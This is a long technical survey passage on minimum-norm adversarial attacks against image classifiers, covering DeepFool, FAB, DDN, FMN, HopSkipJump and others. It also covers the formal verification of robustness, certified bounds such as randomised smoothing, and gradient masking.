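A penalty attack uses much of its computation to find or correct the weight c. Two other groups of attacks don't need this weight. Boundary methods estimate where the decision boundary lies, move to it, and then search along it for a point closer to the original image. Size-limit methods adapt a fixed-budget attack by changing the budget at every step, shrinking it after a success and growing it after a failure.

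### DeepFool's straight-line estimate

*DeepFool* applies the formula for linear classifiers over and over. At each step it treats the margin m as if it fell at a constant rate, and moves the shortest distance that would bring it to zero. Under ℓ2 the step is

δ ← δ − m · ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂²

where m and its gradient ∇m belong to the current altered image. With several classes, the attack estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary and steps towards the nearest one. It stops as soon as the classifier errs, usually within three steps, and then lengthens the whole change by 2% to make sure that it has crossed.

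Suppose that changing a single pixel value by δ gives a margin of 2 − 10δ − 100δ². The boundary is at δ = 0.1, where the margin is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. At δ = 0 the margin is 2 and its slope is −10, so DeepFool estimates that the boundary is at 2/10 = 0.2. The margin there is −4, so the classifier misclassifies the image and the attack stops. The resulting change is twice the smallest misleading one, because the margin falls faster as δ grows.

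The step is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function, and further steps would correct the result, moving from 0.2 back to 0.12 and then to 0.101. DeepFool stops at the first success because it is designed to find a misleading image quickly.

A real image has many pixel values, so DeepFool's perturbation can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. Each step moves towards the boundary nearest to the current image, and the method does nothing to keep the search close to the original. Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *Revisiting DeepFool*, measured both errors on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a ResNet-18 network, they could shrink DeepFool's perturbations to about 90% of their length before the success rate dropped sharply. To check direction, they measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at the altered image.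 This is 1 for the smallest ℓ2 change, which meets the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average change was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length. The penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues needed 2.4% and took over 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for DeepFool, and the fast gradient sign method needed 12%. These results are now historical, because both rival attacks are long out of date as measures of the smallest change. One experiment in the DeepFool paper is still useful as a warning. After a network had extra training on fast-gradient examples, the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement in its robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected.

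### Correcting the direction

Suppose an attack reaches the boundary by changing two pixel values by (0.3, 0.4), a length of 0.5, and near this point only the second value affects the margin. The change of 0.3 is then wasted. If the boundary stays flat, the smallest change that reaches it is (0, 0.4), with a length of 0.4.

SuperDeepFool, the attack that Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues propose, gets there in one step. It runs DeepFool until the classifier errs, computes the gradient w of the margin at that point, and keeps only the part of the change that lies along w:

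δ ← (δ · w / ‖w‖₂²) w

With w = (0, −10), this turns (0.3, 0.4) into (0, 0.4). If the boundary is curved, the shorter change may no longer mislead the classifier. The attack then runs DeepFool again from the new point. This point is usually close to the boundary, where the straight-line estimate is more accurate. The attack stops when a projected change still misleads the classifier.

This raised the average cosine on ResNet-18 from 0.14 to 0.72, which still leaves an angle of about 44 degrees. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the mean size of the change fell from 0.17 to 0.11, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32.

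SuperDeepFool does not help in the single-pixel example. With only one pixel value, there is no sideways part to remove, so the projection leaves 0.2 unchanged and the attack returns it. An evaluator can handle such cases with a short bisection between the original and the final image, which needs only forward passes.

### Staying near the original

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, builds a pull towards the original image into every step. Croce and Hein designed it for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. One iteration runs as follows:

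1. Estimate the boundary from the gradients at the current image, choosing the wrong class whose boundary seems nearest.
2. Find the point on this estimated boundary nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original. Both must satisfy the box constraint.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points. The weight on the original's point is a/(a + b), where a and b are the distances of the current image and the original from the estimated boundary. A cap, usually 0.1, keeps this weight small.
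4. If the classifier errs, record the image and then move 10% of the way back to the original.

In the two-value example, the move back goes from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.27, 0.36). This point is 0.04 from the boundary and the original image is 0.4 from the boundary, so the weight is 0.04/0.44, or about 0.09. The next image is at (0.245, 0.4), where the change has a length of 0.469. After ten such rounds, the length is 0.402.

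The move back also corrects the result in the single-pixel example. FAB first steps to 0.2, like DeepFool, and then moves back to 0.18. The margin there is −3.04 and its slope is −46, so the estimated boundary is at 0.114. That point also misleads the classifier, so the attack moves back to 0.1025, and its next estimate is 0.1000.

The full attack overshoots each estimated boundary slightly, by 5% in most of Croce and Hein's tests, to help it cross. It ends with three interpolations between the best image and the original, which only remove small errors. Starting from DeepFool's answer of 0.2, the attack would try 0.067, 0.091 and 0.098, all too small to mislead the classifier, so the answer would stay at 0.2.

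FAB has no step size to tune and, like DLR, is unaffected by the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left it with 90.2% robust accuracy. Rescaling the logits and using a larger step size reduced this to 2.5%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3% without either change.

Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the first step needs a gradient for every class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this takes too much time and memory. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that follows the boundary with one chosen class at a time, starting with the second most likely, and counts any misclassification it finds as a success.

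### Starting from the wrong side

The Brendel–Bethge attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from an image that the model puts in another class. Pintor and colleagues describe its two stages. The attack first uses ten steps of bisection between this image and the original to find a point near the boundary. It then follows the boundary, and at each step it looks within a small radius ρ of the current image for the point on the estimated boundary that is closest to the original.

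Bisection alone solves the single-pixel example. Starting from δ = 1, ten bisection steps give a misleading change of 0.1006. In the two-value example, with ρ = 0.1, the attack moves from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4), then to (0.1, 0.4) and finally to (0, 0.4). The length of the change falls from 0.5 to 0.447, 0.412 and 0.4.

Small steps keep the attack in a region where its estimate of the boundary is reliable. The attack also works for all four norms, but each step requires solving its own optimisation problem, and the starting image affects which part of the boundary the attack explores. Pintor and colleagues ran it from three starting images and kept the best result.

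### Shrinking and widening a limit

Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, takes only the direction of the change from the gradient. The length depends on whether the last attempt succeeded. Rony and colleagues designed it for ℓ2. With g as the unit-length gradient of the training loss, α as the step size and γ usually 0.05, its rules are:

- ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current image misleads the classifier, and ε ← (1 + γ)ε if it does not
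- δ ← ε · (δ + αg) / ‖δ + αg‖₂

The second rule takes a step towards misclassification and then rescales the whole change to length ε, whether it was longer or shorter before.

In the single-pixel example, the limit starts at 0.2, the size DeepFool found. That change succeeds, so the next limits are 0.19, 0.1805 and so on. The thirteenth reduction gives 0.1027, which succeeds, and the fourteenth gives 0.0975, which fails. The limit then goes up by 5% to 0.1024, down by 5% to 0.0973 and up again to 0.1022. A 5% cut followed by a 5% increase multiplies the limit by 0.9975, so the successful sizes shrink slowly, reaching 0.1001 at the 33rd update. The next success, at the 36th, is larger, at 0.1049. Because the limit never settles, the attack has to store the smallest successful change it has found.

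Fast Minimum-Norm, or FMN, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues use three rules for the limit:

- If the attack has not yet succeeded, ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + m/‖∇m‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm.
- If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
- If the current image succeeds, ε becomes (1 − γ)ε or the size of the smallest successful change so far, whichever is less.

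The change itself follows the gradient of the margin:

δ ← δ − α∇m/‖∇m‖₂

The attack then projects δ to within the limit and clips the image to the pixel range. For ℓ0 the projection keeps the largest changes, up to the permitted number, and sets the rest to zero.

The first rule makes the same straight-line estimate as DeepFool. In the single-pixel example it gives 2/10 = 0.2, but FMN uses this as a limit it can still tighten. Both γ and α fall along a cosine curve over the run. If γ starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.0001, it is about 0.025 halfway through a 100-step run and 0.0013 at step 90, so the limit swings less and less around the boundary.

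DDN always rescales a change to the size limit, whereas FMN leaves it as it is if it is already within the limit. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling makes exploration hard under the other norms, especially the sparse ones. They also replace DDN's cross-entropy with the logit difference, which is less prone to vanishing gradients. FMN can start from an image of another class, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does.

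### Tuning the search

FMN's results depend on its step size, loss and optimiser. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made these parts interchangeable and automated their selection. They also dropped FMN's initial distance estimate, so the attack starts with no size limit. They tested only ℓ∞ attacks.

HO-FMN combines three losses (cross-entropy, the logit difference and the scale-free ratio DLR) with four combinations of optimiser and step-size schedule, which gives 12 configurations. For each one, it tries 32 sets of numerical settings and records the median perturbation. The first eight sets are spread over the permitted ranges. Bayesian optimisation chooses the other 24, using a statistical model to predict the median for untried settings and picking those whose predicted median is small or uncertain. DLR was the best loss on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but the logit difference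 was best on two of the three ImageNet models.

On the CIFAR-10 models, the top configuration lowered measured robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with standard FMN. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN was also stronger than Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, on seven of the nine models. That count uses whichever of three configurations did best on the test images. The configuration that ranked first during tuning beat the better of two Auto-PGD versions on four models, tied on one and lost on four.

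Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds, against about 7.5 for one FMN run on 128 images. Once tuned, the attack (HO-FMN) took about 5 seconds per batch, while Auto-PGD with five rounds of bisection over the perturbation budget took 18 to 20. The time saved makes up for tuning a single configuration after roughly 2,400 images. The median distances were 0.053 for HO-FMN and 0.054 for Auto-PGD. This difference means little, because five halvings of a range of 32/255 can only locate a distance to within 1/255, or 0.004.

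In 2026, Scionis and colleagues removed the need for this bisection by making Auto-PGD adjust its size limit as it runs. Their version, APGD-min, uses FMN's distance estimate to set the first limit. It shrinks the limit towards the smallest successful change after a success and widens it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the limit. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and restart from the best misleading image found so far.

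APGD-min handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, it uses the exact projection from *Mind the Box*, whereas FMN projects and clips in two steps.

### When only the label is visible

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't see the margin or the gradient, but can still tell whether a change succeeds. That is enough for the bisection described above when the image has one pixel value, but when it has thousands, the attacker uses most of the queries to find a direction in which to change them.

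The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published in 2018, searches by random trial and error. It starts from a misclassified image, takes a small random step that leaves the distance to the original image unchanged, and then takes a small step towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the new image, the attack keeps it, and otherwise it tries again. It adjusts the step sizes according to how often recent steps succeeded. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge reported that the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per ImageNet photograph to converge.

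HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright (2020), estimates the gradient's direction from labels. At a point near the boundary, it tries B small random changes u₁, …, u_B and computes

(1/B) · Σ sᵢuᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the model errs and −1 if it does not. The sideways parts of the random changes largely cancel out, and the average points into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in this direction, bisects back to the boundary and repeats.

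The estimate is rough. On a flat boundary in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, an estimate from 100 random changes has an expected cosine of about 0.14 with the true direction, and one from 400 has about 0.28. HopSkipJump therefore uses more queries for each estimate as it closes in, normally 100√t in round t. Over thirty rounds, the estimates take about 11,200 queries, and the steps and bisections add more. This is far fewer than the Boundary Attack needs but still about ten times as many as a typical 1,000-step gradient attack, which also searches more precisely.

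### How the attacks compare

Pintor and colleagues compared five ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 test images per model, allowing each 1,000 forward passes. Each cell in the table below gives two median distances. The first uses the best of several settings or starting points for each image, and the second uses one setting for all images. A failed attack counts as an infinite distance.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, trained against ℓ∞ | MNIST, provable ℓ∞ robustness | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 |
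|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.49 / 1.63 | 4.22 / 5.15 | None | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| FAB | 1.45 / 1.54 | 1.36 / 1.59 | 2.97 / 16.30 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 1.06 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1.43 / 1.75 | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 1.10 |
| DDN | 1.46 / 1.47 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| FMN | 1.41 / 1.61 | 1.23 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 1.56 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

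With settings chosen for each image, the attacks give nearly the same results on the standard model and both CIFAR-10 models. Their results differ much more on the two robust MNIST models. The limit of 1,000 passes hurts Carlini and Wagner's attack because its search over c needs more. Pintor and colleagues conclude that FMN is less sensitive to its settings than the other attacks. Under ℓ2, however, DDN is less sensitive than FMN, since with a single setting its median is smaller than or equal to FMN's on four of the five models.

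FMN's advantage is clearer under the sparse norms. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes, FMN and the Brendel–Bethge attack both had a median ℓ0 count of 8 when settings were chosen for each image. When the same settings were used for all images, FMN's median rose to 11 and Brendel–Bethge's to 28. Under ℓ1, with settings chosen for each image, the medians were 3.04 for FMN, 3.75 for Brendel–Bethge and 4.79 for FAB.

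Most of these attacks converge quickly on easy models. On the standard MNIST model, FAB, Brendel–Bethge, DDN and FMN came within 10% of their final ℓ2 distance after 12 to 20 passes, compared with 110 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On the provably robust model, they needed between 190 and 532 passes. FAB also takes longer per pass because it computes gradients for all ten classes. On the CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, it took 84 milliseconds per pass, while the other four took 24 to 27.

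Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues tested larger networks. These are their median ℓ2 distances, with the number of gradient computations in brackets:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard WideResNet | ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
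| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |

Success rates were at least 99.3%, except for FMN's 97.3% on CIFAR-10. SuperDeepFool's speed is more impressive than its lead in distance, which is only 0.01 over the next-best attack in each column. ALMA, which adapts its penalty weight, ran for just 100 steps here, and its earlier results with 1,000 steps suggest that a longer run would close most of the gap.

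On the provably robust MNIST model, SuperDeepFool succeeded on every digit with a median change of 1.37, using 52 gradients. ALMA's median was slightly smaller, at 1.26, but it used 1,000 gradients. FMN also used 1,000 and failed on 11% of the digits. Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues list DDN's median as 1.97, but this is probably a misprint for 0.97, the figure in the ALMA paper, which reports the same success rate for DDN. DDN therefore very likely found smaller changes than SuperDeepFool.

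Minimum-norm attacks can also be competitive at a fixed budget. With 1,000 queries each on a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, FMN misled the network on 65.8% of images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.15, and PGD on 61.7%. Results for adversarially trained models are more mixed. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy, which is lower for stronger attacks, over several models and budgets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, they measured 56.1% with DeepFool, 44.9% with PGD and 36.4% with FAB using ten restarts. In the worst single case, DeepFool overestimated robust accuracy by 91 points. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB, at 31.8% against 33.2%.

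These papers' claims of overall superiority are dated. DDN took first place for untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition, but in a black-box setting, with attacks computed on substitute models. The comparisons of FAB in 2020 and FMN in 2021 still show where each method struggles, but they predate APGD-min. In their largest ensembles, of 12,000 queries each, Scionis and colleagues gave APGD-min 9,000 queries under ℓ1, 7,500 under ℓ∞ and 2,900 under ℓ2. They gave DDN none under any norm, and FMN none under ℓ2. Their pool did not include FAB, Brendel–Bethge or SuperDeepFool, so the ensembles do not show how those attacks would perform today.

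### Choosing an attack

| Situation | First choice | Second attack to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, fewer than 100 gradients per image | SuperDeepFool, then a short bisection | DDN |
| ℓ2, 1,000 queries or more | ALMA | APGD-min or DDN |
| ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | APGD-min with restarts | FMN |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | FMN |
| Only the predicted label is visible | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack, if queries are cheap |
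| A distance with no practical projection | ALMA | Carlini and Wagner's penalty search |

Some attacks benefit more than others from extra computation. SuperDeepFool is deterministic and stops by itself, so running it again gives the same answer. FMN and APGD-min can use more steps and random restarts, and restarts account for most of the APGD-min queries in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ ensembles. Evaluators who have many models to test can use SuperDeepFool for a first pass. When Abdollahpourrostam and colleagues replaced Auto-PGD with it in AutoAttack, a standard sequence of fixed-budget attacks, the number of gradient computations fell by 23% to 65% on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Measured robust accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.8 percentage points, so the faster version was sometimes the weaker attack.

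Gradient attacks need gradients that are useful as well as accessible. FAB is a sensible addition when a network's logits are unusually large, because their scale does not affect the attack. If part of the model has no gradient, every gradient attack in the table may fail on images for which HopSkipJump can still find a misleading change.

The last row of the table concerns the distance. A size-limit attack must project the image back within its limit at every step, which is quick for the ℓp norms, slow for Wasserstein distance and only approximate for LPIPS. ALMA and the penalty attacks avoid this projection because they need only the gradient of the distance.

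## Checking whether a smaller change exists

Suppose the best available attack misleads a classifier with a change of length 0.5. The smallest misleading change, d*(x), is then at most 0.5. Ruling out smaller ones requires a proof that covers every permitted change below a given size. If a verifier, a program that constructs such proofs, rules out misleading changes smaller than 0.3, then d*(x) lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

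On a robustness–perturbation curve, this image is robust at a budget of 0.2, not robust at 0.6 and undecided at 0.4. Counting undecided images as misclassified gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and counting them as correct gives an upper bound.

Many verifiers check whether a misleading change exists within one given size, so evaluators use bisection to narrow the range for the smallest one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. For one input, it found a misleading ℓ∞ change within 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. Larger sizes usually take longer to rule out. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

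### Why proofs are hard

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). A unit is off when its input x is negative and on when x is positive. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear, and the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But the aircraft network's 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns.

Katz and colleagues prove that checking such networks is NP-complete by turning a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single unit can evaluate a clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃:

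1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not C" is 1 − C. The results for n clauses add up to n only if every clause is true, so deciding whether the network's output can reach n also decides whether the formula can be satisfied. A method that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and no such method is known.

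This describes the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to check. The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear constraints. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the rule output = max(0, input), and repairs the violations one by one. If the same unit needs five repairs, the algorithm considers the on and off cases separately. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units this way often settled the rest.

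### One unit as linear constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand the problem to a general-purpose solver instead. Suppose a unit's input x always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y = max(0, x) is equivalent to four linear constraints and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
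- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

For example, if l = −2 and u = 3, there are two cases. When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires x to be zero or negative. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x, and the first then requires x to be zero or positive. The layers' weighted sums are already linear, so the solver can minimise the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ size of the change subject to these constraints and the requirement that the network's answer is wrong. An ℓ2 objective is quadratic but needs no extra switches.

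The solver starts by letting each switch a take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem easy to solve but inexact. In the example, a unit with an input of 0 could then output as much as 1.2. The solver removes such errors by setting switches to 0 and 1 in turn, and drops any branch that cannot contain a better solution. This procedure is called branch and bound.

A unit needs no switch if its input cannot change sign within the permitted region. The time a check takes depends more on how many units need a switch than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks that had the same 4,804 units but were trained differently. One needed an average of 121 switches and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other needed 546 and took 136 seconds.

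For some networks, the method settled every test image and so gave the exact robust accuracy. Each row below describes a network with the same architecture, trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of the size shown:

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy proved by an earlier, cheaper method | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy estimated with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 89.3% | 90.5% |
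| 0.3 | 65.0% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.4 | 37.5% | 51.0% | 60.8% |

PGD's estimate was 0.3 points too high at the smallest budget and nearly 10 points too high at the largest. It was most likely to miss images whose smallest misleading change was close to the budget. Today's attack ensembles would probably miss fewer. The estimates from proofs that need little compute were further from the true value than PGD's in every row.

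### How far one attack was from the minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to check Carlini and Wagner's attack on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten digits and all nine wrong classes for each, which gave 90 targeted searches. The attack supplied the upper end of the range, and bisection narrowed it to 0.001. They repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. These are the results for searches that finished:

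| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, proven minimum | Average improvement per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six ℓ1 searches finished on the standard network, too few to be useful. The 11.6% for that network under ℓ∞ is also uncertain, because more than half of those searches ran out of time and their images may give different results.

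The average error was 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had started towards the wrong part of the boundary. Starting with a small step towards the proven minimum fixed this, but starting with random steps did not help much. The errors also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the proven minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's result, so averaging over target classes would not have cancelled the error.

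The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' distances more accurately than the distances themselves. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3, because it overestimated both distances by similar proportions. The ratio would be less accurate for a defence that hides its gradients, because the attack would overestimate one distance far more than the other. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the smallest misleading change smaller.

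### How large a network verifiers can handle

Current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex. The leading ones compute a lower limit on the margin over the whole permitted region. If that limit is positive, the image is robust. If not, they split a unit into its on and off cases and compute the limit again for each.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example that shows why the method used to compute that limit matters. Adapted to robustness, the example has two pixel changes, δ₁ and δ₂, each between −ε and ε. A network computes s = δ₁ + δ₂ and t = δ₁ − δ₂, and its margin is 1 − s − t. This equals 1 − 2δ₁, so the smallest misleading change is 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks only the range of each value. It therefore allows s and t to reach 2ε at the same time, which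 is impossible, and proves robustness only up to 0.25. Methods such as CROWN express their limits as linear functions of the original pixels, so δ₂ cancels out and they give the correct answer of 0.5. They still lose some accuracy at every unit that might switch.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report what these methods can do within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Many of these questions concern small networks or don't involve images. The image classifiers include residual networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, for CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 images. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the permitted change is only 1/255. By comparison, ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has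 about 25 million parameters. The competition also includes VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions concern it, and some of those allow only one pixel to change.

Verifiers can leave many images undecided even on much smaller networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. It proved 60.3% of them robust and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the network's robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

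Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two graphics cards, and completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. But their method does not divide the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for each unit, which take up most of the memory when the verifier splits units.

Better searches for misleading changes also help, because finding one settles the question immediately. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens the upper and lower limits together, and its upper limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were markedly tighter than PGD's.

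A computed proof also depends on the program and its arithmetic. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers had to allow for rounding, since an image very close to the boundary can change class when a different program runs the same network. Minimum-norm attacks produce such images, so an evaluator should recheck them in the software that will run the model.

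### Cheaper lower bounds

For a large network, an evaluator may have to accept a looser bound. One approach limits how fast the margin can change. If no change of length r can move it by more than L · r, where L is called a Lipschitz constant, then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L · ‖δ‖₂

No change shorter than m(x)/L can therefore mislead the classifier. With a margin of 2 and an L of 10, the bound is 0.2. For a linear classifier, L is the length of the weight vector and the bound is exact. For a deep network, a simple way to get a valid L is to multiply each layer's maximum stretch factor. Three layers that can each triple a length give an L of 27, even if no change is tripled by all three, so the bound is often far below the size of the smallest misleading change.

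L has to bound the slope throughout the region, not only at the original image. In the earlier single-pixel example, the margin was 2 − 10δ − 100δ² and the boundary was at 0.1. Using the slope at the original image, 10, would give a bound of 2/10 = 0.2, twice the true minimum. The steepest slope before the boundary is 30, which gives a valid bound of 2/30 ≈ 0.067.

The CLEVER score, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the steepest slope near the image by measuring the gradient at many random points and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values. It then divides the margin by this estimate. The result is an estimate rather than a bound, because the samples can miss the steepest point. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until δ = 0.1 and then drops to −1 within 0.001. Few samples will land on the drop, and the rest will have a slope of zero, so the score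 can be far above 0.1.

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image that Seferis and colleagues apply to text answers, gives a real guarantee, but for a different classifier. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no ℓ2 change shorter than

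R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter that answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The formula works because moving the image by a distance r can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and the class keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) reaches zero. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a probability of 99% gives 0.58.

In practice, p is estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius to about 3.8σ for 100,000 noisy copies, because even if all of them are classified the same way, 99.9% confidence only shows that p is at least 0.99993. For ℓ∞, the radius must be divided by √n, which reduces 0.32 to about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10. None of these radii is a lower bound on d*(x) for the original network, which classifies images without added noise.

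### When gradients hide the boundary

Large errors in measured distance often come from gradient masking, in which small misleading changes exist but the model's gradients don't help an attack find them. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which made the logits so large that the gradients rounded to zero. Using a loss based on logits raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 100%.

In a two-class network, if the correct class leads by 2 logits, the wrong class has a probability of 0.12. Multiplying the logits by 100 does not move the boundary between the classes, but it lowers this probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

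A preprocessing step that rounds pixel values can also remove the gradient, and one that adds fresh noise can make it unreliable. Such failures were common. Carlini and colleagues note that other researchers soon broke more than half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They suggest applying a new defence to a network small enough to verify. A proof for the small network is little evidence about larger models, but a defence that fails on the small network is unlikely to work on a large one.

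### Classifiers trained by trial and reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues show how masking can arise without anyone designing it. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class partly at random and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had 88.5% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 90.7% for ordinary supervised training.

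Its gradients were less useful to an attacker. During a PGD attack, their length was about 0.1, against 0.6 for the supervised network. The cosine between one step's gradient and the next was about −0.2, against 0.8, so successive steps partly undid each other. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
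| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Targeted FAB | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD examples made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The attacks use different settings, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Reinforcement learning shows a large advantage only under plain PGD. The ℓ2 budget of 7.0 was reason enough to doubt that result, since it is fourteen times the standard budget for CIFAR-10.

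The transferred examples are the strongest evidence of masking. In the same transfer test, the reinforcement-learning network kept 48.8% accuracy on PGD examples made with its own gradients but only 8.3% on those from the supervised network. The direct attack therefore missed an existing misleading change for at least 40% of the images. Zou and colleagues also conclude that this training disrupts the search for misleading images but does not remove them.

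The results do not show that the two networks have equal distances, because two models can have the same robust accuracy at one budget and different accuracies at others. Smaller gradients don't show that the boundary is farther away either, because the distance also depends on the margin. Zou and colleagues prove a lower limit on the margin during an attack, but it depends on how far the particular PGD run has moved the image. Another attack may move it farther within the same budget.

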